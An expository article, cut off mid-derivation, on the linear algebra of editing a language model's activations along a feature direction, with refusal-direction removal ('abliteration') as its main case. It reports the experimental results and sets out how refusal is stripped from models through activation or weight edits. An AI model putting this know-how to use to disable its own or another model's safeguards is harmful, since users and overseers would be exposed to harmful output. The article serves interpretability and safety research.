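# Projecting Out or Reflecting a Feature Direction: Why Some Edits Reverse a Model's Bias Instead of Removing It

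## How a behaviour can correspond to a direction inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. While it runs, it holds large arrays of numbers, and some of its behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, grow stronger or weaker with a particular pattern in those numbers. Researchers call such a pattern a direction, and they can edit a model along it. Projection removes the part of the model's internal activity that lies along the direction, while reflection keeps that part at full size but reverses its sign. Someone who wants to rid a model of a bias, meaning a tendency to favour or avoid something, would normally choose projection, because reflection seems to swap the bias for its opposite. In practice, the effects of the two edits are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest.

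### Activations and the residual stream

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these lists then pass through a stack of layers. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list. This running list is called the residual stream. Because every layer reads from the stream, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it, and a change at one point can affect every later layer and the model's output. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

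An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. In Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion adjustable parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. One can treat it as a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name, but directions in the space, which mix many of the numbers in fixed proportions, often do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If an activation extends far along the furriness direction, the model is representing its input at that layer as strongly involving fur. The activation for an input about cats would also extend far along a direction for pointy ears, and a single activation extends to some degree along thousands of directions at once.

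### The coefficient and its sign

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that activations had only two numbers each, and take the direction r = (0.8, 0.6). Its length is 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which makes it a unit vector. To find how far an activation x lies along r, multiply the matching entries and add the products. This is the dot product, r·x, and with a unit vector it gives the coefficient of x along r:

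- x = (3, 1) has the coefficient 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.
- x = (−3, 4) has the coefficient −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.
- x = (−2, 1) has the coefficient −1.6 + 0.6 = −1.

The coefficient is positive when the angle between x and r is less than 90 degrees, zero when it is exactly 90 degrees, and negative when it is greater. A large activation does not necessarily have a large coefficient. The longest of the three arrows, (−3, 4), is the only one whose coefficient is zero.

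A large positive coefficient on the furriness direction can be read as "a lot of fur" and zero as "no fur", but the meaning of a negative coefficient is less clear. A value of −1 might represent some opposite of furriness, less fur than usual, or nothing that the later layers respond to, and the dot product alone doesn't determine which. Real models do produce negative values. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots the signed coefficients of 393 items along a refusal direction. The items that the model refused mostly have large positive values, and the ones it answered wrongly mostly have values near zero or below it. So in that model, the absence of refusal corresponds to a range of values on both sides of zero.

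### Finding a direction by subtraction

Researchers usually calculate the direction as a difference in means. They run the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that do not, record the activations at the same place in the model each time, average the activations for each group of prompts, and subtract one average from the other.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the average activation is (5, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), the r used above. The coefficient along r is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless average. The gap between these coefficients always equals the length of the difference vector, which is 5 here.

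Both averages have coefficients on the same side of zero. Subtracting one average from the other keeps the direction and distance between the two groups but discards their positions along the line, so nothing in the method makes zero the neutral point.

The method picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in subject and vocabulary as well as in whether the model refuses them, so a researcher who calls the result a "refusal direction" needs a further test to support that label.

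### The linear representation hypothesis

Two averages almost always differ, so subtracting one from the other almost always gives a direction, whether or not the model represents the concept that way. The linear representation hypothesis is the further claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea is older than current models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", as though a single gender direction ran through the space.

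*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, which needs two dimensions because no single coefficient can increase steadily from Monday to Sunday and then arrive back at Monday. The weak version has many supporting cases, including refusal, but it is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case is not one of the features that are linear.

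Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, a place in that model, a feature and a set of data. One of their examples shows how much the result can depend on the choice of feature. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to recover the state of the board. The probes were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time when classifying stones as black or white, but 99 per cent of the time when classifying them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The board was linearly readable, but through a different feature from the one a human observer would try first.

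A probe can succeed even when the model's later layers don't use the information it reads from the activation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three things that "linear" can mean: that a simple classifier can read a concept from the activation, that pushing the activation along a direction steers the output, and that the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. The second matters most for editing a model, and only an intervention can test it.

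*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) hypothesizes that an activation's coefficient, its projection onto the direction, should increase or decrease monotonically with the presence of the property. This orders activations by how much of the property is present. It does not determine the coefficient at which the property is absent, or imply that coefficients on the other side of that point represent an opposite property.

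### Refusal as the test case

Most of the work on editing along a direction goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Developers train chat models to follow instructions but decline harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues suspected that a model's response to all kinds of harmful requests depends on one shared internal feature. If so, deleting the feature should stop the model from refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

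They tried both on 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then selected one. In the first experiment, they removed the component along that direction throughout the model while it answered 100 harmful requests. They scored each answer for refusal, based on whether it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and for safety, based on whether a separate model classified it as free of harmful content. The safety score is needed because a model could drop the stock phrases and still supply nothing harmful.

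Refusal fell sharply across the models. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The model almost never refused, and the classifier labelled its output harmful in 85 of 100 cases.

In the second experiment, the researchers instead added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them and give reasons. When asked for five books about machine learning, Google's Gemma 7B replied that providing such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful.

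Together, the experiments are much stronger evidence than a probe could give. Removing the direction shows that refusal in these models depends on it, and adding it shows that it is enough to trigger refusal with the rest of the model in place. In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) checked whether refusal is so delicate that removing any component of that size would disrupt it. In a small reproduction on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered refusal of harmful requests, but removing a random direction of matched size did not.

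The edit is also fairly selective. Arditi and colleagues found little change on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeats the construction on newer models. Removing the direction from one of them, OLMo, lowered its refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but barely changed a measure of its moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75). The same paper reports refusal rates of 0.25, 0.575 and 0.62 for the unedited OLMo, depending on the requests and the testing set-up, so refusal figures from different studies may not be comparable.

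Arditi and colleagues do not claim to know what the direction represents, and they allow that it may track something like harm or danger instead of refusal itself. Later work places refusal in a broader subspace, and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes the single direction as one dominant axis of that subspace.

A further limit, which matters more for distinguishing between removing a bias and reversing it, is that a refusal score cannot fall below zero. A model with no inclination either way about harmful requests would score close to zero, and so would a model strongly inclined to fulfil them. The first experiment shows that refusal went away, but it was not designed to show which of these two conditions replaced it.

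### What "abliteration" names

The removal can be made permanent by altering the model's weights, its stored parameters, so that its components no longer write anything along the chosen direction. This version of the edit spread quickly among hobbyists under the name "abliteration", coined by a developer known as FailSpy, who released models modified this way in 2024. The Hugging Face card for one of them, *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3*, explains the word as a play on "ablate", the usual term for disabling part of a system to see what it does, and "obliterated". FailSpy wanted to distinguish these models from "uncensored" ones, which owe their behaviour to further training. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) also credits FailSpy with the coinage.

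FailSpy's stated aim was a model that had lost a behaviour and was otherwise unchanged. According to the model card, the model may still occasionally refuse or lecture the user about ethics. The card uses a separate term, "augmentation", for strengthening a feature. Research papers have kept this sense of "abliteration". Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, defines it as projecting a model's weight matrices orthogonal (at right angles) to a refusal direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the word for a projection applied while the model runs, with an adjustable weight that sets how much of the component is removed. An abliterated model is therefore ordinarily one in which somebody has tried to bring the coefficient along the refusal direction to zero, not to turn a positive coefficient negative.

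*Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) compared a projection with an edit that flips the coefficient's sign. The projection left activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while the flip moved them into the opposite cluster. But a projection can also move an activation past the harmless average. In the two-dimensional example above, harmless requests had an average coefficient of 1.4, so projection moves a harmful request from around 6.4 to zero, below that average. The coefficient's sign hasn't flipped, but the edit looks like a reversal because the activation has gone from well above the harmless average to somewhat below it.

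## Projection and reflection as exact operations

Projection and reflection are two settings of one formula. For an activation x with the coefficient r·x, the part of x that lies along r is (r·x)r. The formula subtracts that part λ times, where λ (lambda) is the strength of the edit:

x′ = x − λ(r·x)r

Taking the dot product of r with both sides, and using r·r = 1, gives the new coefficient:

r·x′ = (1 − λ)(r·x)

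The edit multiplies the coefficient along r by 1 − λ and leaves everything orthogonal to r unchanged. The coefficient becomes zero at a strength of λ = 1, which is projection, and changes sign at λ = 2, which is reflection.

With x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the coefficient is simply the first number:

| λ | Coefficient multiplied by | x′ | Length of x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 1 | (3, 4) | 5 |
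| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1.5, 4) | 4.27 |
| 1 (projection) | 0 | (0, 4) | 4 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | (−1.5, 4) | 4.27 |
| 2 (reflection) | −1 | (−3, 4) | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | (−6, 4) | 7.21 |

Any strength λ above 1 reverses the coefficient's sign, but only reflection also preserves its size. At λ = 1, the edit has already removed the whole component, so a researcher who raises λ further to remove a concept more thoroughly instead adds a component of the opposite sign.

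Reflection also turns negative coefficients positive. It sends (3, 4) to (−3, 4) and (−3, 4) to (3, 4). If r is a refusal direction, a harmless request that starts with a negative coefficient ends up with a positive one. Finding out whether a real model would then refuse the request requires an experiment.

Papers write the formula in different ways. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds α times the component instead of subtracting it, so projection is α = −1 and reflection is α = −2. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the strength w and divides the component by |r|², the squared length of r, because its r need not have length 1. Without this division, the edit would multiply the coefficient by 1 − λ|r|². An intended projection (λ = 1) along a vector of length √2 would then be an exact reflection, and one along the raw difference vector (4, 3)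 from the earlier example would multiply the coefficient by −24.

An edit's name also doesn't reliably indicate its strength. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses "projection ablation" for an edit with strengths from 2 to 20. If that strength multiplies the component as λ does, a strength of 2 would reflect the component, and higher strengths would reverse it and make it larger.

### Length and normalisation

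The squared length of x′ is x′·x′. Multiplying this out gives |x|² − 2λ(r·x)² + λ²(r·x)², or

|x′|² = |x|² − λ(2 − λ)(r·x)²

The factor λ(2 − λ) is zero at strengths 0 and 2, so reflection (strength 2) preserves the activation's length exactly. The factor reaches its maximum of 1 at strength 1, so projection shortens the activation more than any other strength does. In the example, projection reduces the squared length from 25 to 25 − 9 = 16.

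This matters because models normalise their activations before using them. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, note that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply RMSNorm before both parts of each layer. RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its numbers, then multiplies each number by a constant that the model learned in training. The division gives every activation the same length, so the next part of the layer receives information about the activation's direction but not its original length.

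Normalisation divides each activation by its root mean square. For (3, 4), the root mean square is √(25/2), about 3.54, which gives (0.85, 1.13). For the projected activation (0, 4), it is √(16/2), about 2.83, which gives (0, 1.41). The reflected activation (−3, 4) has the same root mean square as the original and becomes (−0.85, 1.13). After normalisation, projection has made the second component 25 per cent larger, even though that component is orthogonal to r, while reflection has left it unchanged. Projection followed by normalisation therefore removes the component along r and enlarges all the others.

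The other components grow more when more of the activation lay along r. If the coefficient is a tenth of the activation's length, they grow by only half a per cent, but in the example the coefficient is six tenths of the length. The side effect is therefore largest for the activations that the edit is meant to change, since the component along r is most prominent in them.

Vu and Nguyen describe the same operations in terms of angles. If the activation's length is held fixed, projection rotates it until it is at 90 degrees to r. The activation (3, 4) starts at 53 degrees to r, so projection turns it through 37 degrees. Reflection turns it exactly twice as far, through 74 degrees, and leaves it at 127 degrees to r.

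In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested how much information about a concept is in an activation's length and how much is in its direction. They used seven models and datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes did almost as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes that had only the length did little better than chance. For these concepts, then, the information is mostly in the direction.

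But activation length still affected how well the models worked. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations strongly towards a concept, letting them grow modestly longer reduced perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by up to a factor of 1.8 and barely changed the strength of the concept in the output.

Normalisation discards length, so it is not obvious why preserving length should help. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. There may be a simpler explanation. The model normalises only the copy that each part of a layer reads, so the residual stream keeps its length, and later layers' additions change a long stream proportionately less than a short one. Projection shortens the stream, so it would give later layers slightly more influence than they have in the unedited model. The experiments used rotations, not projections,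 so they support this only indirectly.

Some methods use reflection, usually called a Householder reflection in linear algebra, because it preserves a vector's length. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, Householder pseudo-rotation. It learns a boundary between desirable and undesirable activations, reflects the undesirable ones across it, and then rotates them towards the desirable ones.

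### Applying an edit more than once

Each application of an edit of strength λ multiplies the coefficient by 1 − λ, so n applications multiply it by (1 − λ)ⁿ. Projecting (λ = 1) twice is the same as projecting once, because the coefficient is already zero. Reflecting (λ = 2) twice restores the original activation, because −1 times −1 is 1. Edits of strength 0.5 and 1.5 both leave a quarter of the original coefficient after two applications, but only the 1.5 edit reverses the sign each time.

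These rules assume that the edit applies to every activation. If a reflection applies only to activations on one side of the boundary, as in Householder pseudo-rotation, applying it again does not undo it, because the first pass leaves no activations on that side.

Projection also destroys information that reflection preserves. It maps (3, 4), (−3, 4) and (100, 4) all to (0, 4), so the original vector cannot be recovered from the result. Reflection changes only the sign of the coefficient, so a later layer that responded to the coefficient's size and ignored its sign would respond exactly as before.

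Researchers often edit the residual stream at many layers, and each layer adds something new between edits. Suppose the stream starts with a coefficient of zero along r, the first layer adds 2, and the second adds 3. With no edit, the total is 5. One reflection at the end gives −5. If we instead reflect after each layer, the first reflection turns 2 into −2, the second layer brings this to 1, and the second reflection gives −1.

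The two results differ because the first layer's contribution goes through both reflections, which cancel, while the second layer's goes through only one. With more layers, the contributions alternate in sign. The final coefficient can therefore be smaller but keep its original sign. If the first layer adds 3 and the second adds 2, reflecting after each layer leaves +1, compared with +5 without the edits. Projecting after each layer leaves zero whatever the layers add.

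The example treats the layers' contributions as fixed. In a real model, the second layer reads the edited stream and may add something other than 3, so the arithmetic shows only the edit's direct effect.

### Editing activations and editing weights

Besides editing the stream while the model runs, a researcher can edit the weights, as in abliteration. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the stream, the edited version is

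W′ = W − λrrᵀW

where rrᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying along r. This applies the original formula to whatever W writes.

Arditi and colleagues prove that the two kinds of edit are equivalent for projection. Writing their argument in terms of coefficients, for any λ, shows why the result does not extend to reflection. Suppose the stream has coefficient c when it reaches a layer, and the layer adds a.

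- Editing the stream afterwards gives (1 − λ)(c + a).
- Editing only what the layer writes gives c + (1 − λ)a.

The second is larger than the first by λc, so for any nonzero λ the two agree only if c is zero. Projection makes c zero if it has also removed the component from everything written to the stream earlier, including the initial activations, which come from the token embedding table, and any constant terms that the layers add. If the weight edit leaves out one of these, its component stays in the stream, whereas an activation edit at every layer would remove it.

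This condition takes more work to meet in some models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) projected a refusal direction out of four reasoning models. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Each sub-network has its own output, so a weight edit has to cover all of them.

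Reflection does not make c zero, so it matters where the edit takes place. With the two layers that add 2 and 3, the coefficients are:

| Edit | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Projection, in the activations or the weights | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection of the stream after each layer | −2 | −1 |
| Reflection of the stream once, at the end | 2 | −5 |
| Reflection in the weights | −2 | −5 |

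Reflecting the weights and reflecting the stream once at the end both produce a final value of −5, but the second layer receives −2 when the weights are reflected and 2 when the stream is reflected at the end. A paper that reports the effect of "reflecting" a direction therefore needs to specify where and how often it applied the reflection. A complete projection has the same effect whether it is applied to the weights or the activations.

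Partial projections have the same problem. The adjustable edit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* acts at each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. If every strength were 0.5, the last layer's contribution would have its component along the direction halved once, but a component present in the stream from the beginning would be halved 62 times and practically vanish. A weight edit of strength 0.5 would halve the component of every contribution once. The two edits would therefore have the same nominal strength but quite different coefficients.

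An activation edit can also depend on the activation. One version of Vu and Nguyen's method, for example, acts only if the coefficient is positive. A weight edit that multiplies by a fixed matrix cannot check the sign, so it treats positive and negative contributions alike.

### Several directions at once

A concept may involve more than one direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, handle this by removing a whole subspace, which consists of every combination of a chosen set of directions. They put the directions into the rows of a matrix V and calculate

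P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V

Multiplying an activation by P gives the part of it that lies in the subspace. The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalised kind of division that corrects for overlap between the directions. Wang and colleagues subtract Px once, which projects out the subspace. With a strength λ, the edit becomes x′ = x − λPx, which again projects at λ = 1 and reflects at λ = 2. The length formula still holds with |Px|² in place of (r·x)². If V has a single row, P is rrᵀ/|r|², which gives the one-direction formula with the division by |r|² included.

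Projecting out two overlapping directions one after the other, without correcting for the overlap, can reverse the sign of a coefficient instead of setting it to zero. For example, the activation might be (3, 4, 2) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Removing the subspace the two directions span gives (0, 0, 2), which has a coefficient of zero along both. Projecting out only the first direction gives (0, 4, 2), which has a coefficient of 2.4 along the second. Removing that component gives (−1.92, 2.56, 2). The coefficient along the first direction has gone from 3 to 0 to −1.92.

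Two ordinary projections, applied one after the other, can reverse the sign of a component. The first projection removes the component along the first direction. If the second direction points partly along the first, the second projection then subtracts from a component that is already zero, which can leave it with the opposite sign. This doesn't happen when the two directions are at right angles.

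Projecting out more directions removes more of the activation. In Qwen2.5-3B, Wang and colleagues found that projecting out three or five directions began to make the output incoherent. One direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests in both that model and Llama 3.1 8B. Even five did not reliably control refusals outside a safety setting, such as when a prompt told the model to decline every question. The experiment does not show whether the incoherence came from the activation's reduced length or from the loss of something else that the extra directions carried.

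### Subtracting a fixed vector

Another common edit looks similar on paper:

x′ = x − sr

The amount s is the same for every activation, whereas projection and reflection subtract an amount that depends on the activation's coefficient. Arditi and colleagues note that one can build the fixed-s edit into a model by changing a constant term that a layer adds, without changing any matrices.

In the earlier example of harmful and harmless requests, subtracting the gap of 5 moves the harmful average to exactly where the harmless one was:

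| Edit | Harmful average | Harmless average | Harmful minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Subtract 5 | 1.4 | −3.6 | 5 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflection | −6.4 | −1.4 | −5 |

Subtraction keeps the gap between the groups, projection closes it, and reflection reverses it. But subtraction moves both groups, so the harmless requests end up where neither group was before.

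Subtracting s from an activation's coefficient r·x has the same effect as an edit of strength λ = s/(r·x). With s = 5, a coefficient of 10 is halved, a coefficient of 5 becomes 0 (a projection), and a coefficient of 2.5 becomes −2.5 (a reflection). A coefficient that is already negative moves further from zero. Subtracting one fixed vector can therefore weaken a component in some activations and reverse it in others.

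Arditi and colleagues compared the damage done by subtraction and projection by measuring loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On Gemma 7B's own replies to harmless instructions, the model's loss was 0.201 before any edit, 0.228 after projection and 0.656 after subtraction. Subtraction raised the loss more even though they applied it at only one layer and projection at all of them. The result depends on the text, though. On replies from a standard set of instructions, Llama 3 8B's loss was 1.912 both before and after subtraction, and 1.944 after projection.

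Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, also found that adding a fixed vector did more harm than projection. Adding a refusal vector to Llama 2 7B lowered its scores on general tests, while projection changed the scores of the models they tested by about a point or less. This doesn't compare the two edits directly, because they projected out a different direction, one they had linked to mistaken refusals of safe requests.

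A fixed shift can still succeed where projection fails. When Vu and Nguyen tried to suppress refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, a shift of carefully tuned size reduced the proportion of replies containing a refusal phrase from 0.92 to zero, while projection left it at 0.92. In Qwen2.5 7B, projection reduced the proportion from 0.97 to 0.06. Vu and Nguyen chose their direction by its similarity to the candidates from other layers, while Arditi and colleagues tested how each candidate affected refusal. This difference may explain why projection was less reliable for Vu and Nguyen. One can also increase the size of a shift until it works, even past the point where the coefficient changes sign, whereas projection has no adjustable size.

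However, a larger shift does not always have a larger effect. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed shift with rescaling a subspace as ways to control sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. The rescaling method multiplies the part of an activation inside the subspace by β² and the rest by β, both measured from a nonzero centre. Relative to the rest, the subspace part changes by a factor of β, which plays the role of 1 − λ. Since β runs from 0.5 to 1.8, the method never reaches projection or reflection.

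Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the strength setting and the behaviour averaged 0.92 for rescaling and −0.12 for the fixed shift. A correlation of 1 would mean that more strength always produced more of the intended effect. Rescaling also acted on subspaces of 100 or 150 dimensions while the shift used one direction, so rescaling alone may not explain the gap. Shrinking the component made the models more sycophantic and enlarging it made them more honest, so the behaviour moved in opposite directions from its starting point although the component never changed sign.

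## Why a coefficient of zero is not always neutral

Projection and reflection both treat zero as the coefficient at which a concept is absent, but computing the direction as a difference in means doesn't make zero neutral. The neutral coefficient is the concept's reference point. For refusal, the usual candidate is the average coefficient on harmless requests, because the model already answers those normally. If the reference point is far from zero, an exact projection can move the coefficients of harmful requests past it or leave them well short of it.

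### Three cases with the same gap

Suppose that in each of three models, the average coefficient is 10 higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The models differ only in where the two averages lie.

| Original averages (harmful, harmless) | After projection | After reflection | Harmful average relative to the original harmless average, before and after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (−10, 0) | 10 above, then level |
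| (5, −5) | (0, 0) | (−5, 5) | 10 above, then 5 above |
| (20, 10) | (0, 0) | (−20, −10) | 10 above, then 10 below |

At (10, 0), projection does what its users normally intend. It moves harmful requests to the harmless average and leaves the average for harmless requests unchanged. Reflection moves harmful requests to −10, where neither group was before.

When the average coefficient is 5 for harmful requests and −5 for harmless ones, zero is the midpoint between the groups. Projection therefore moves harmful requests only halfway to the harmless average, and it moves harmless requests 5 units towards the harmful average. Reflection brings harmful requests all the way to the harmless average, but it also moves harmless requests to the original harmful average.

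At (20, 10), projection moves harmful requests from 10 above the harmless average to 10 below it, which exactly reverses their position relative to that average.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let a be the harmful average and b the harmless one. Before projection, the harmful average is a − b above the harmless average. Afterwards it is at zero, which is −b relative to the harmless average. Projection acts as a reflection about the harmless average if the second number is the negative of the first:

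−b = −(a − b), so b = a/2

The harmless average has to be half the harmful average. This condition comes from a derivation, which doesn't show that any real model meets it.

The same reasoning covers other positions. An edit of strength λ, measured from zero, takes the harmful average to (1 − λ)a. Measured from the harmless average, it has an effective strength of

λa/(a − b)

The effective strength of projection is 1 at (10, 0), 0.5 at (5, −5) and 2 at (20, 10). In the earlier two-dimensional example, with averages of 6.4 and 1.4, it is 1.28, a mild overshoot. At (0, −10), it is zero, so projection leaves the harmful average alone and raises the harmless one to the same value. At (−5, −15), it is −0.5, and projection moves harmful requests further from the original harmless average.

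When the harmful average is 20 and the harmless average is 10, projection matches a reflection about 10 only for the harmful average, which both move to zero. The reflection would leave the harmless average at 10 and preserve the differences between individual requests, whereas projection sets every request's coefficient to zero.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine how the model will behave. Later layers might respond to an unusually low coefficient as a strong push towards compliance, or they might have received so few such activations in training that the output breaks down.

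### Where harmless activations lie

Arditi has remarked that the coefficient along the refusal direction is approximately zero for most harmless prompts and very positive for harmful ones, and gives this as one reason why projection worked so much better than subtracting the direction. This pattern matches the (10, 0) case. It would also explain why, according to Arditi, two ways of making a model refuse harmless requests work about equally well: replacing their coefficient with the harmful average, or adding the harmful average to it. The two methods differ only by the original coefficient, so they should have similar effects if that coefficient is close to zero.

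The remark is a general observation, and geometry gives a reason to expect exceptions. The harmless coefficient equals the length of the average harmless activation times the cosine of its angle to r. If that activation has length 100 and the gap between the groups is 10, tilting r only about 6 degrees from perpendicular to the activation gives a harmless coefficient of 10, which is the (20, 10) case. The same tilt in the other direction gives (0, −10), where projection leaves the average harmful activation unchanged.

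Activations tend to share a large common component. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, looked at the residual stream after the last layer of three models. The absolute cosine between the average activation on harmless prompts and the average over all prompts was between 0.83 and 0.99. Activations there cluster around one direction, far from the origin, so even a small overlap between that direction and r matters. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes that the refusal direction used in abliteration also contains part of the harmless mean.

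The harmless coefficient sums what many parts of the model write to the residual stream, so there is no obvious reason for it to be exactly zero. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, split the refusal direction in four models into contributions from individual components. On harmless prompts, attention tended to write at right angles to the refusal direction or against it. Writing against it would push the harmless average below zero, unless other components offset this.

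### Measuring an edit from a reference point

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that earlier editing methods take the origin as a meaningful default without justification. They say it often isn't one, because the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not "none" and typical activations are often far from the origin. They propose treating the amount of refusal in an activation as an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, is affine because the two scales have different zeros.

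With a unit vector r and a reference coefficient c, the family of edits from the previous section becomes

x′ = x − λ(r·x − c)r

and the new coefficient is c + (1 − λ)(r·x − c). The edit now shrinks or reverses the distance from c instead of the distance from zero. Setting c = 0 gives back the plain edits. At λ = 1 the result is an affine projection, which gives every activation the coefficient c. At λ = 2 it is an affine reflection, which turns each coefficient r·x into 2c − r·x.

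Marshall and colleagues use the affine projection with the harmless average as c, and can then add back a chosen multiple of the difference between the two averages. A multiple of 0 moves every activation to the harmless average, and a multiple of 1 moves it to the harmful average. If the harmful average is 20 and the harmless average is 10, these multiples give coefficients of 10 and 20 for every prompt.

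They tested the method on ten models, editing one layer near the middle of each and using Llama 3 70B to judge whether the replies were refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the coefficient largely determined whether the model refused. At 0 it responded to a harmful request without refusing, and at 1 it refused even to list things to consider when changing careers. When they added the difference vector without projecting first, the result still depended on the prompt.

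Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 is a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries a running summary forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Plain projection made it output strings of digits, punctuation and word fragments. With the affine edit, it produced coherent text and began to comply with a harmful request. After inspecting the activations, Marshall and colleagues concluded that plain projection was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2.

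This would be expected if the network's harmless activations lie far from zero along r. But Marshall and colleagues don't give the two average coefficients, so we can't tell whether projection overshot the harmless average, as at (20, 10), or moved activations a damaging distance with some other pair of averages. The model also produced nonsense rather than becoming unusually willing, which is evidence of damage and not of a reversed bias.

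Marshall and colleagues' results also suggest that the harmless average is not a perfect reference point. In Llama 3 8B, control was most consistent at settings of −0.5 and 1.5 rather than 0 and 1. A setting of −0.5 puts every activation half a gap beyond the harmless average, which is an effective strength of 1.5 for the average harmful request. If the harmless average were exactly neutral, going past it should have been unnecessary. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that the projection may not fully erase the information. The model's neutral point may also lie somewhat below the average for harmless prompts.

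Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, compared plain and affine edits on more models, and neither was better throughout. The table gives the approximate proportion of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, using their method of selecting a direction:

| Model | Plain projection | Affine projection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.78 |
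| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.57 |

They take this as a sign that some models represent refusal linearly and others affinely. The comparison can't establish this, because they applied the plain edit at every layer and the affine edit at only one. The larger models might have needed edits at more layers, regardless of the reference point.

### A comparison that changes only the reference point

Dang and Ngo's experiments avoid this problem because all their edits act in the same place, after the last layer. From there, the model only normalises the activation and then multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. This makes it possible to calculate an edit's exact effect on the output.

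The proof is short. Write θ for the angle between x and r, and d for the number of entries in x. The edit subtracts λ(r·x)r from the activation. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so the edit subtracts λ(r·x) times a fixed list of numbers from the scores, one number for each token. Dang and Ngo call this list the footprint of the direction, f. Normalisation divides everything by the activation's length, which turns r·x into cos θ and introduces a factor of √d. The new scores are

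k × (old scores − λ√d cos θ f)

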